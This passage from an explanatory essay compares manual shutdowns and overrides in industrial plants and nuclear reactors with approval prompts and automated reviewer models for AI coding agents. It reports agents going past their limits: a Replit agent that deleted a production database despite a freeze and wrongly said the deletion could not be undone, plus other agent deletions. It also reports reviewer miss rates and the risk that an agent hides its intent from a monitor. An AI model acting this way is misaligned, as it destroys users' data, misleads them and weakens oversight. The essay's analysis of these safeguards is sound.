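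The two studies measure different things, so both may be right. Floor traders can improve trading in general even if late orders distort the closing price. Much of the harm that Hu and Murphy describe comes from a privilege the exchange gives its floor brokers. The exchange could withdraw that privilege and still keep people on the floor.

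## How have plants and reactors kept manual shutdown?

A trading firm that presses its kill switch can usually restart the same day, but a refinery that shuts down in an emergency may lose several days of output, and the sudden cooling strains its equipment. Refineries, chemical works and other process plants therefore have a strong reason to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. They have still kept a manual shutdown button, and so have nuclear reactors, including new designs in which the operators have no safety tasks.

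### One system to run the plant, another to stop it

In a process plant, one computer system controls the process from minute to minute. It might read the level in a storage tank and adjust the inlet valve. A second system, the safety instrumented system, does nothing until a measurement passes a dangerous limit, and then it shuts the equipment down. It has its own sensors, its own computer (the logic solver) and usually its own valves. If the control system's level gauge sticks, the tank keeps filling, but the safety system's separate high-level sensor can still trigger it to close the inlet. If one computer did both jobs, a single fault could cause the overflow and disable the protection against it.

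A safety sensor can fail in two ways. It may read "normal" whatever the tank's level, and nobody notices until a technician tests it or the tank overflows. Or it may signal danger when there is none and cause a spurious trip. Every spurious trip disrupts the plant immediately, while a dangerous failure has no effect until an emergency. A manager can therefore see plenty of evidence that a sensor is a nuisance and almost none that it is useful.

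The easiest response to a troublesome sensor is a bypass, a switch or software setting that makes the logic solver ignore the sensor. Technicians need bypasses to test sensors without stopping the plant. Bypasses become a problem when one meant for an hour's test is left on because staff are tired of false alarms.

### Letting the sensors vote

Designers can reduce false trips by installing several sensors and requiring more than one to signal before the system trips. Suppose each sensor fails dangerously once every 50 years on average and signals falsely once every 10. Technicians test every sensor once a year and take no more than 24 hours to repair one that signals falsely.

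The chance that a single sensor has failed unnoticed rises from zero just after a test to about 2% just before the next one. The average is 1%, so the sensor misses about 1% of demands (real emergencies in which the protection should act).

With two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown ("one out of two"), the protection fails to shut the plant down when needed only if both sensors have failed. The chance that both have failed t years after a test is (0.02t)², which averages 0.02²/3, or about 0.00013, over the year. But either sensor can also cause a false trip, so the rate of false trips doubles to one every five years.

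With three sensors, of which two must agree ("two out of three"), a miss again requires two failures. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high, 0.0004. A false trip requires a second sensor to give a false signal while the first is being repaired. Together the three sensors give 0.3 false signals a year, and the chance that one of the other two gives a false signal within the next 24 hours is 0.2/365. Multiplying these gives 0.00016 false trips a year, or one in about 6,000 years.

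| Arrangement | Share of demands missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | One in 5 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | One in about 6,000 years |

The 6,000-year figure is unrealistic because sensors of the same make, on the same pipe, calibrated by the same technician, can all fail together. If 5% of each kind of failure affects all the sensors at once, the trio causes a false trip about once in 200 years and misses 0.0009 of demands, compared with 0.0006 for the pair. The trio still causes about 38 times fewer false trips than the pair. The calculation also leaves out the valves. If the only shutdown valve sticks open, three working sensors cannot stop the flow.

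The pair gives the best calculated protection while it is switched on, but false trips can lead staff to switch it off. Suppose they bypass it for one weekend after each false trip while they look for the fault. Two days in five years would raise its share of missed demands from 0.00013 to about 0.0012, three times the trio's figure in the table. If a false trip costs $500,000 in lost output, the pair also costs the plant $100,000 a year in false trips, while the trio costs about $2,600 even with shared causes included. In the break-even model, the third sensor lowers the cost of the protection far more than it lowers the benefit. It also lets technicians test one sensor while the other two stay in service.

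### The interlock at Institute

A protective system can also become a nuisance without giving any false alarms. On August 28, 2008, a waste-treatment vessel burst at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The vessel used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide. An interlock, an automatic block on an unsafe step, was designed to keep methomyl out until the solvent was hot enough to decompose it as fast as it arrived.

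According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2011 report, the vessel's heater had trouble reaching that temperature for a long time before the accident. Operators had become used to bypassing the interlock and letting the heat of the reaction finish warming the vessel. On the night of the accident, they had also not filled the vessel with clean solvent first. Methomyl built up to a dangerous concentration and then decomposed in a runaway reaction. The two workers had gone to find out why the pressure was rising.

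The bypass was one of several causes. The plant was restarting with a new control system that operators had not fully learned, and managers had not completed the pre-restart checks. But the interlock had been set correctly, and it was a nuisance because of a fault in the heater. A better heater would have removed the reason for the bypass, much as a third sensor does.

### A button that avoids the computer

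IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, covers both bypasses and manual shutdown. A plant may keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures, such as an extra operator watching the liquid level, give enough protection in the meantime.

The standard requires a means of manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver (the safety computer). The button has to act directly on the valves, breakers or other devices that stop the process. Typically, electric power keeps compressed air on a valve, and the air holds the valve open against a spring. Pressing the button cuts the power, so the air escapes and the spring closes the valve, even if the computer has frozen. The AI agent that went on deleting a Gmail inbox had no comparable stop that its owner could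 reach from her phone.

The requirement does not apply where a plant's own safety specification directs otherwise. Some processes have to shut down in a particular order, so closing every valve at once can be dangerous. EU machinery law similarly requires an emergency stop on most machines but exempts those where a stop would not reduce the risk.

A hardwired button is cheaper than most of the overrides described so far and takes little skill to press, but someone has to test it and someone has to be there to use it.

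### Running the plant by hand

Some plants cannot safely stay stopped. An aluminium smelter passes electric current through cells of molten salt at about 960°C. If the current fails for more than a few hours, the contents of the cells begin to freeze, and restarting them can take months. Such a plant needs a manual fallback as well as a stop control.

On March 19, 2019, ransomware encrypted files across the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Hydro disconnected its plants from one another and switched to manual operation. Its smelters kept producing with more work by hand. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for individual customers suffered more, because staff could no longer look up the orders. A week later, most of that division was running at 70–80% of normal output, but its building-products unit had almost stopped.

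Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired employees who remembered the older methods came back to help. Hydro paid no ransom, but the attack cost it roughly $70 million. Hydro could still make metal without its computers because the machines had local controls and people knew how to use them. Some plants lacked a paper record of what each customer had ordered, which would have cost very little to keep.

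On December 23, 2015, hackers used stolen passwords to take over the control-room computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Working remotely, they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen and could not regain control of it. The hackers also damaged the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again.

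Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The companies kept operating some equipment manually for months. They could do so because the breakers had manual controls and enough trained people lived within driving distance. American specialists who studied the attack warned that utilities with more automation and fewer field staff might find recovery harder.

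### Why older reactors have separate manual controls

In the most common type of US reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Opening a pair of circuit breakers cuts the power to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. The automatic protection system opens the breakers when a measurement passes its limit, and an operator can also open them with a switch.

In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the automatic signal failed to open the breakers twice in four days. The second time, operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The automatic signal relied on a part of the breaker that had stuck after poor maintenance. The manual switch worked because it also powered a separate coil that could open the same breaker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later had plants connect the automatic signal to that coil as well.

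When plants began to replace older electronics with software, the same concern returned, because voting protects against a fault in one channel but not against a programming error that every channel shares. In 1993 the NRC's commissioners decided that control rooms with digital protection must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of it and different in design. In 2023 the commission kept this policy but allowed companies to propose another approach if the plant would be as safe.

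The policy calls for more than a stop button because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. At first, radioactive decay in the fuel gives off about 6–7% of full power, which for a large reactor is more than 200 megawatts of heat that has to be removed. Operators therefore need to be able to start the cooling by hand and see whether it is working. In an older plant's safety case, some of these steps may be credited actions, which are human actions that the case relies on to prevent or limit an accident.

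Operators can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically after a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. Because of a misleading reading, the operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. The argument for designs that need no operator action is based as much on accidents like this one as on saving wages.

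### Part 53: when nobody has to act

Since April 29, 2026, companies have been able to license new US reactors under a set of rules called Part 53. It is optional, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains, so a company may still use the older rules. The official text, in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), divides plants into two classes according to whether their safety depends on credited human actions. A plant that credits none is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". It has to meet five criteria, which eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets out:

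- The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
- Its risk assessment shows that people do not need to act in any of the events analysed.
- The design assigns no required safety function to a credited human action.
- A credible human mistake cannot disable the safety features, and an equipment failure does not leave someone having to operate them by hand.
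- No important human action is needed for adequate defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection, so that safety never rests on one alone.

Three Mile Island would have failed the fourth criterion, which requires that a plant be protected without its operators' help and also from their actions.

The industry tried to loosen the criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, wanted a plant to qualify if it needed no human help for a fixed period, and suggested seven days or 72 hours. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) refused, because a fixed period would not show that the plant had reached a safe final state without anyone's help. It also rejected a proposal to list "digital software/controls" among the ways to meet the fourth criterion, which it reserves for very robust protection such as the physical properties of the design. The NRC told another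 commenter that a plant may still use automated systems to meet its safety goals. But a program that only rejects an operator's command is unlikely to count as protection against that operator's mistakes.

### Who may press the button

At a plant that credits human actions, each operator needs an individual licence. Applicants take an examination that the NRC has approved in advance. Operators then need a medical examination every two years, another skills test at least every two years, and a new licence every six years.

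At a self-reliant plant, a general licence covers anyone whose job may involve the reactor's controls, without an application, provided they meet its conditions. The company trains and examines these "generally licensed reactor operators" under a programme the NRC has approved, and sends the NRC their names once a year. They are subject to drug and alcohol rules but don't need the medical examination. Under the proposed version of the rule, this arrangement was estimated to save about $2 million per plant.

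Although the safety case never relies on them, these operators must be qualified to start a reactor shutdown "from necessary locations". They must also be able to understand the plant's data, assess an emergency and send out maintenance staff. If the licence conditions do not fit an emergency, one of them may authorise a departure from those conditions to protect the public.

The NRC's draft rule required designers to give generally licensed operators a way to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were working, but it didn't require this for plants with individually licensed operators. A commenter pointed out that individually licensed operators might also work off-site. If automation handled the chain reaction safely, a designer might decide that they needed no shutdown control. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to every plant.

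The 1993 policy and IEC 61511 both require, in different ways, that the operator's signal avoid the plant's computers, but the final clause itself does not. A designer can meet the clause with a switch and a wire if the operator is in the control room, but a signal from an operator 500 miles away has to cross a communications network, so the button works only when that connection does.

### Refusing a demand for power

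Part 53 also lets automation make one decision that the older rules kept from it. In load following, a reactor changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows this if something can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety or that the equipment cannot meet. That can be a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the one in the safety case. Any one of these is enough, so no person has to approve or even watch each change.

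Leaving the person out is reasonable here. Demand may change hundreds of times a day, nearly always harmlessly, and an operator who had to accept every change would soon give them as little attention as Claude Code's users gave its approval prompts. The clause is weaker in another respect, because it does not require the system that refuses a demand to be separate from the one that follows it. If a company used one control system for both, a single fault could make that system accept a demand it should have refused. The reactor's ordinary protection could still shut it down, but the plant would have lost the first of its two barriers.

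### Reactors with nobody on site

The pressure to save on operators is strongest for microreactors. According to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*, these are designed to generate 20 megawatts of electricity or less, while a large Westinghouse AP1000 generates 60 times that much. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people. If they cost $750,000 a year in total (an invented figure), the post adds about 8 cents per megawatt-hour for an AP1000 running 90% of the time, and $19 for a 5-megawatt reactor running just as often. Having one person at a time monitor ten of these small reactors remotely would cut that to $1.90.

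In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. Eligibility would depend on design features, and NRC slides on the proposal confirm that there would be no fixed limit on power. Under the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a plant would be "operator-independent" if it needs no operator action to keep the radiation dose below a set limit. Devanney's critical blog post *Part 57* gives this limit as 10 millisieverts outside the site boundary, roughly three years of natural background radiation for an American.

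Generally licensed operators would run these plants. The NRC would no longer approve their training programme in advance, but it would still approve how the company examines them. The design would still have to let operators start a manual shutdown immediately, and they would still be allowed to depart from licence conditions in an emergency. The NRC does not expect these operators to have any part in keeping the plant safe, but it reasons that nobody can predict every situation a plant might meet.

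Several details of the proposal assume that operators may work off site. Rules on drugs, alcohol and fatigue would extend to people working at remote control stations. Companies using more highly enriched fuel at sites without staff would have to check their stock every six months instead of every twelve. Devanney concludes that a plant could in theory have no on-site staff, if the NRC approved it. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be allowed to oversee several reactors.

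The NRC estimated that the whole proposal, including faster licensing, would save the agency and the industry between $3.8 billion and $11.8 billion, depending on the discount rate. An executive order required the agency to issue the final rule by November 23, 2026.

### Is a remote shutdown button enough?

Supporters of the new rules argue that small reactors can do without the staff that large ones need because less can go wrong. Just after shutdown, the fuel in a 20-megawatt microreactor gives off about 4 megawatts of heat, compared with more than 200 for an AP1000. Many small-reactor designs would remove this heat by natural convection, with no pumps to start and no cooling that an operator could turn off by mistake. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* presents the proposal as building on decades of experience with university and research reactors. It argues that rules written for large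 plants may add cost and delay to small ones without a matching gain in safety.

One critic of Part 53 wanted generally licensed operators to hold the same kind of licence as other operators and to meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that people with so little effect on safety need less oversight. This answer follows from the five criteria, but it relies entirely on the analysis that shows a plant meets them. Another commenter, Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, asked for an on-site manager on every shift with authority over everything that happens at the plant. He traced early nuclear accidents partly to the difficulty of managing such complex sites. The NRC found his proposal too restrictive for a rule meant to cover many designs.

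The critics' best evidence is the lack of operating experience. Canary Media reported that no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC published its proposal. Research reactors have a long record, but with staff in the building. By contrast, the 1981 task force on flight engineers had years of two-pilot jet flights to judge by. The Breakthrough Institute favours lighter rules, but it also warns that the proposal's success will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

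The attack on Ukraine's grid is a useful test of those assumptions. Hackers could cut off a remote operator from a microreactor, or a storm could bring down the connection. If the design meets the criteria, the reactor stays safe even if nobody can use the shutdown button. But if the safety analysis is wrong, the button is the last resort, and the event that makes it necessary may also disable it. A designer could reduce this risk by making the reactor shut itself down whenever it loses contact for more than a set time. Each outage over the limit would then cause a spurious trip, and a company with an unreliable satellite link would soon be tempted to lengthen the limit or switch the function off. Using two or three independent links, with a shutdown only if all of them failed, would reduce that temptation.

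A reactor can shut down safely and still leave its customers without heat or power. The NRC expects microreactors to serve remote communities and military bases, where the reactor may be the only source of both. Ukraine's technicians could drive to the substations and restore power by night, but an Arctic village might wait days for someone to fly in and restart its reactor. A limit on radiation dose doesn't cover the danger of houses freezing in winter. The village would need its own manual fallback, probably a fuelled diesel generator and a neighbour who knows how to start it.

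## Why are AI agents asking for approval less often?

US nuclear regulators kept the shutdown button even for reactors designed to be safe without it, but AI companies have been more willing to give up the approval prompt. During 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let a second AI model approve a coding agent's actions in place of the user, OpenAI as an option and Anthropic by default. Users can still interrupt either agent while it works, but the agents ask them for approval far less often.

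### How an agent asks, and what the wait costs

The AI model inside a coding agent can run a command only by writing a request, known as a tool call. An ordinary program then carries out the request, refuses it or shows the user an approval prompt. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs approval for most edits, commands and network connections. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the proposed action and then the user's options. Typically the user can approve the action once, approve it and stop being asked about similar ones, or refuse. Recent versions often add an option that approves the command and turns on the automated reviewer, so a user who is tired of prompts can stop them while answering one.

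OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections its commands can reach. It asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox. A person would need three hours to answer 720 prompts at fifteen seconds each. Instead, a second model reviewed the requests, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

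The fifteen-second figure applies only if somebody is at the keyboard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. He said that only auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, makes this kind of work possible.

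### Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic offered auto mode to customers on its Team plan. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, the company began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law.

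Users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Anyone who had already chosen a different starting mode kept it, although they might see a one-time offer to switch. The new default therefore mainly reached people who had never chosen a mode and still saw approval prompts. People who had set Claude Code to skip its checks had to opt in, even though an automated reviewer would be a clear improvement for them.

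### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (2026) sets out the order of decisions:

1. The program applies any rules that the user or their company has written to allow an action, refuse it or ask about it.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the reviewer.
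4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the job.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, and the reviewer blocks the action only if this second stage agrees.

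In March, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. The quick filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together stopped only 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more of the 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, 17% compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could be from about 9% to 30%. Industrial plants make the same tradeoff when they require two sensors to agree before a shutdown.

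In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one real incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block that step because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

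If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Users can override many blocks by specifically asking for the action, but some blocks are fixed. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can also add their own fixed refusals. The strongest is a deny rule, which Anthropic says takes effect before the program consults the reviewer. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips most checks.

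A prohibition typed into the conversation is weaker. The reviewer treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but it knows about the message only from rereading the conversation at every check. The program shortens long conversations to save space, and if the shortened version leaves out the message, the prohibition is lost.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic begins its case for the change by noting that users approve 97% of permission requests. By contrast, they reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because careful users would also approve 97% if that many were fine. Users who reject a plan may just prefer another approach. Still, the company had put the approval rate at 93% in March, so the refusal rate seems to have more than halved within months, though better models may account for some of that.

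How people avoided the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point skipped the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let any command beginning with "python" run without approval. A Python program can do almost anything, so this rule removes most of the protection. One person had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks. Like the operators who bypassed the interlock at Institute, these users got around a safeguard that kept interrupting their work.

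CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

Anthropic then directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, whatever the tester clicked. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones.

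| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have added very little to the reviewer. They blocked six commands that it allowed, or 0.6% of the total, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of the reviewer's 89%. People were also less likely to block the commands the reviewer missed (5%) than the ones it caught (15%), perhaps because the missed commands looked harmless. Ghanem's covariance term describes this pattern.

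Suppose, with invented figures, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes fifteen seconds to answer. Without a reviewer, people like these testers would stop one dangerous command for about every 300 hours they spent answering prompts. If they kept answering every prompt with the reviewer in place, each extra dangerous command they stopped would take about 7,300 hours, 24 times as long, even though they were as attentive as before.

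Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later prompts may also include more testers who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

### Would programmers do better on their own projects?

The testers were working in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, so, like the worker in Huang and colleagues' model, they had little reason to check. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Programmers guarding their own work would probably block more than 13.6%, but they would have to block six and a half times as much to match the reviewer.

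Some people may come close. Some of the 52 real cases in the March test came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action. The company conceded then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also sells the product it was testing and gains if customers leave it running for longer, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable. But a slightly favourable choice of commands could not produce a gap this wide. The study is good evidence that routine prompts catch little when people have no stake in the work, but much weaker evidence about an engineer watching a database she will have to repair.

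The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. In Vorwerck's customer stories, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand.

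Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. If they flagged manual sessions 40% as often as auto sessions, the rate of serious harm among all sessions would be about the same in both modes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to discount the 25% rise in pull requests among auto mode's adopters. At the software company in the study, early users of AI tools were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before adopting the tools.

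### From approving to interrupting

Users were moving away from step-by-step approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. As they moved from approving each step to supervising the agent while it worked, experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

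The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively watching. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases people were supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Counting interruptions per turn can also be misleading. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a newcomer's, interrupting 9% of those turns means slightly fewer interruptions per action than the newcomer makes.

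An agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The February study describes these questions as an important kind of oversight, but auto mode nudges the agent to keep going without asking them. The new default therefore reduces both approval requests and clarifying questions, while the experiment with paid testers measured only the value of approval requests.

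### Codex and other agents

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it differs from Anthropic's in the information it receives and in what happens after a refusal.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions that skip the reviewer** | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
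| **What the reviewer receives** | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
| **Limit on refusals** | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| **What happens at the limit** | Approval prompts return | The agent's turn ends |
| **If the user disagrees with a refusal** | The user can approve a retry | The user can approve one retry, but the reviewer may refuse again |

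The extra material lets Codex's reviewer judge an action in context, but it also means the agent's own account could sway the decision. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless. A reviewer may also make the same errors as the agent, and these tests do not establish whether it does.

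The last row of the table shows that Codex users no longer make the final decision, which is a bigger change than losing a prompt. A Claude Code user can overrule the reviewer on most actions. In Codex, the user's approval is one more piece of evidence for the reviewer, which follows company policy if the two conflict. That can be sensible in a business where the user doesn't own the data.

Both products let the user interrupt the agent at any time and type a correction, so the user can pause the agent as well as stop it. Support for undo is less consistent. Claude Code saves checkpoints of the files it edits, so a user can restore an earlier version, but the checkpoints do not cover files that a shell command has changed or deleted. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, introduced in 2025, put its work on a separate branch for a person to review, who could undo it by declining to merge the branch.

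Agents that act on websites often can't undo their actions, because restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email. An approval prompt is therefore more useful there than before a routine edit. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, asked before consequential steps such as a purchase, and the user could also interrupt it or take over the browser.

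### When an agent deletes a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not reverse the deletion, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

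The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing stopped the agent from changing the live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Either measure would have protected the data without Lemkin having to approve every step. The rollback also shows why people need to be able to find and use undo without relying on the agent's advice.

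A stop button would probably not have helped, just as it would not have helped in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Only a check before the action, by a person, a second model or a fixed rule, can prevent a loss that fast. The Gmail deletions were slower, and a working stop control would have saved much of the owner's email.

Losing approval prompts is therefore different from losing stop controls. An automated reviewer can do much of what approval prompts do and, according to Anthropic's evidence, does the routine part better. But it doesn't replace a person's ability to stop an agent that is doing harmless-looking work for the wrong purpose, or work that nobody wants any more. Removing the prompts also makes stop controls more important, because the agent does more work before anyone checks it.

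Claude Code still has an interrupt, but when an agent works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., nobody is watching to use it. Such a run is closer to the full autonomy that Mitchell and co-authors argued against in 2025. In Anthropic's March design for unattended runs, the program shut the agent down after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. By September, the program still blocked the action at those limits but let the agent keep working.

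The older design gave more protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because the reviewer will often judge similar commands alike and the agent has instructions not to work around a refusal. Even so, three refusals in a row are a reason to find out what the agent is doing. With the change, a few mistaken refusals no longer end a night's work. But unlike the loss of the approval prompt, it weakens a stop control, which had placed no burden on ordinary operation.

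### Code review becomes the bottleneck

After the Nuro engineer finds three pull requests in the morning, the next human check is code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is added to the shared code. This review works like an approval prompt for a whole piece of work, and it is under the same pressure.

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it ten months later. By then AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

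The company kept up mostly by relying on automated review. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the volume also grew, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Roughly half of pull requests were still approved without a comment, but the total number was much larger.

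The same figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so reviewers had not become lazy. There was more code than they could read, and they approved most of the additional pull requests without comment. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before approving it silently, but the record doesn't show whether that happened.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read this cautiously, because many defects and long-term maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reversing the change. The company was enthusiastic about AI and gave developers unlimited budgets for the tools, so other firms may lose a similar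 amount of review but gain less output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related trend in open-source AI research projects, where it examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People usually reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with detectable AI involvement than of the rest, by a median of about eight percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI. This suggests reviewers are paying less attention in general, although experienced reviewers may need fewer comments to make the same points.

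Developers disagree about whether to resist this. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees human review as the obstacle to the productivity that AI promised, and the other wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest toward removing review, instructing its agents that humans must not review code. As a compromise, He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that nobody has read.

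## Can people still use an override they rarely need?

A reviewer can still reject AI-written code, and a pilot can still switch off the autopilot, but these overrides only help if the person notices that something is wrong and knows what to do about it. People mostly learn these skills by doing the job, and they do less of it once it is automated.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave him the tasks they do not know how to automate. He has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. As the automation improves, he takes over less often, and the faults that still reach him tend to be the difficult ones. He therefore needs more skill than average but has had less practice.

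One problem is that operators lose manual skills they rarely use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether a fault or his own handling is making the plant swing. His knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would never have that experience.

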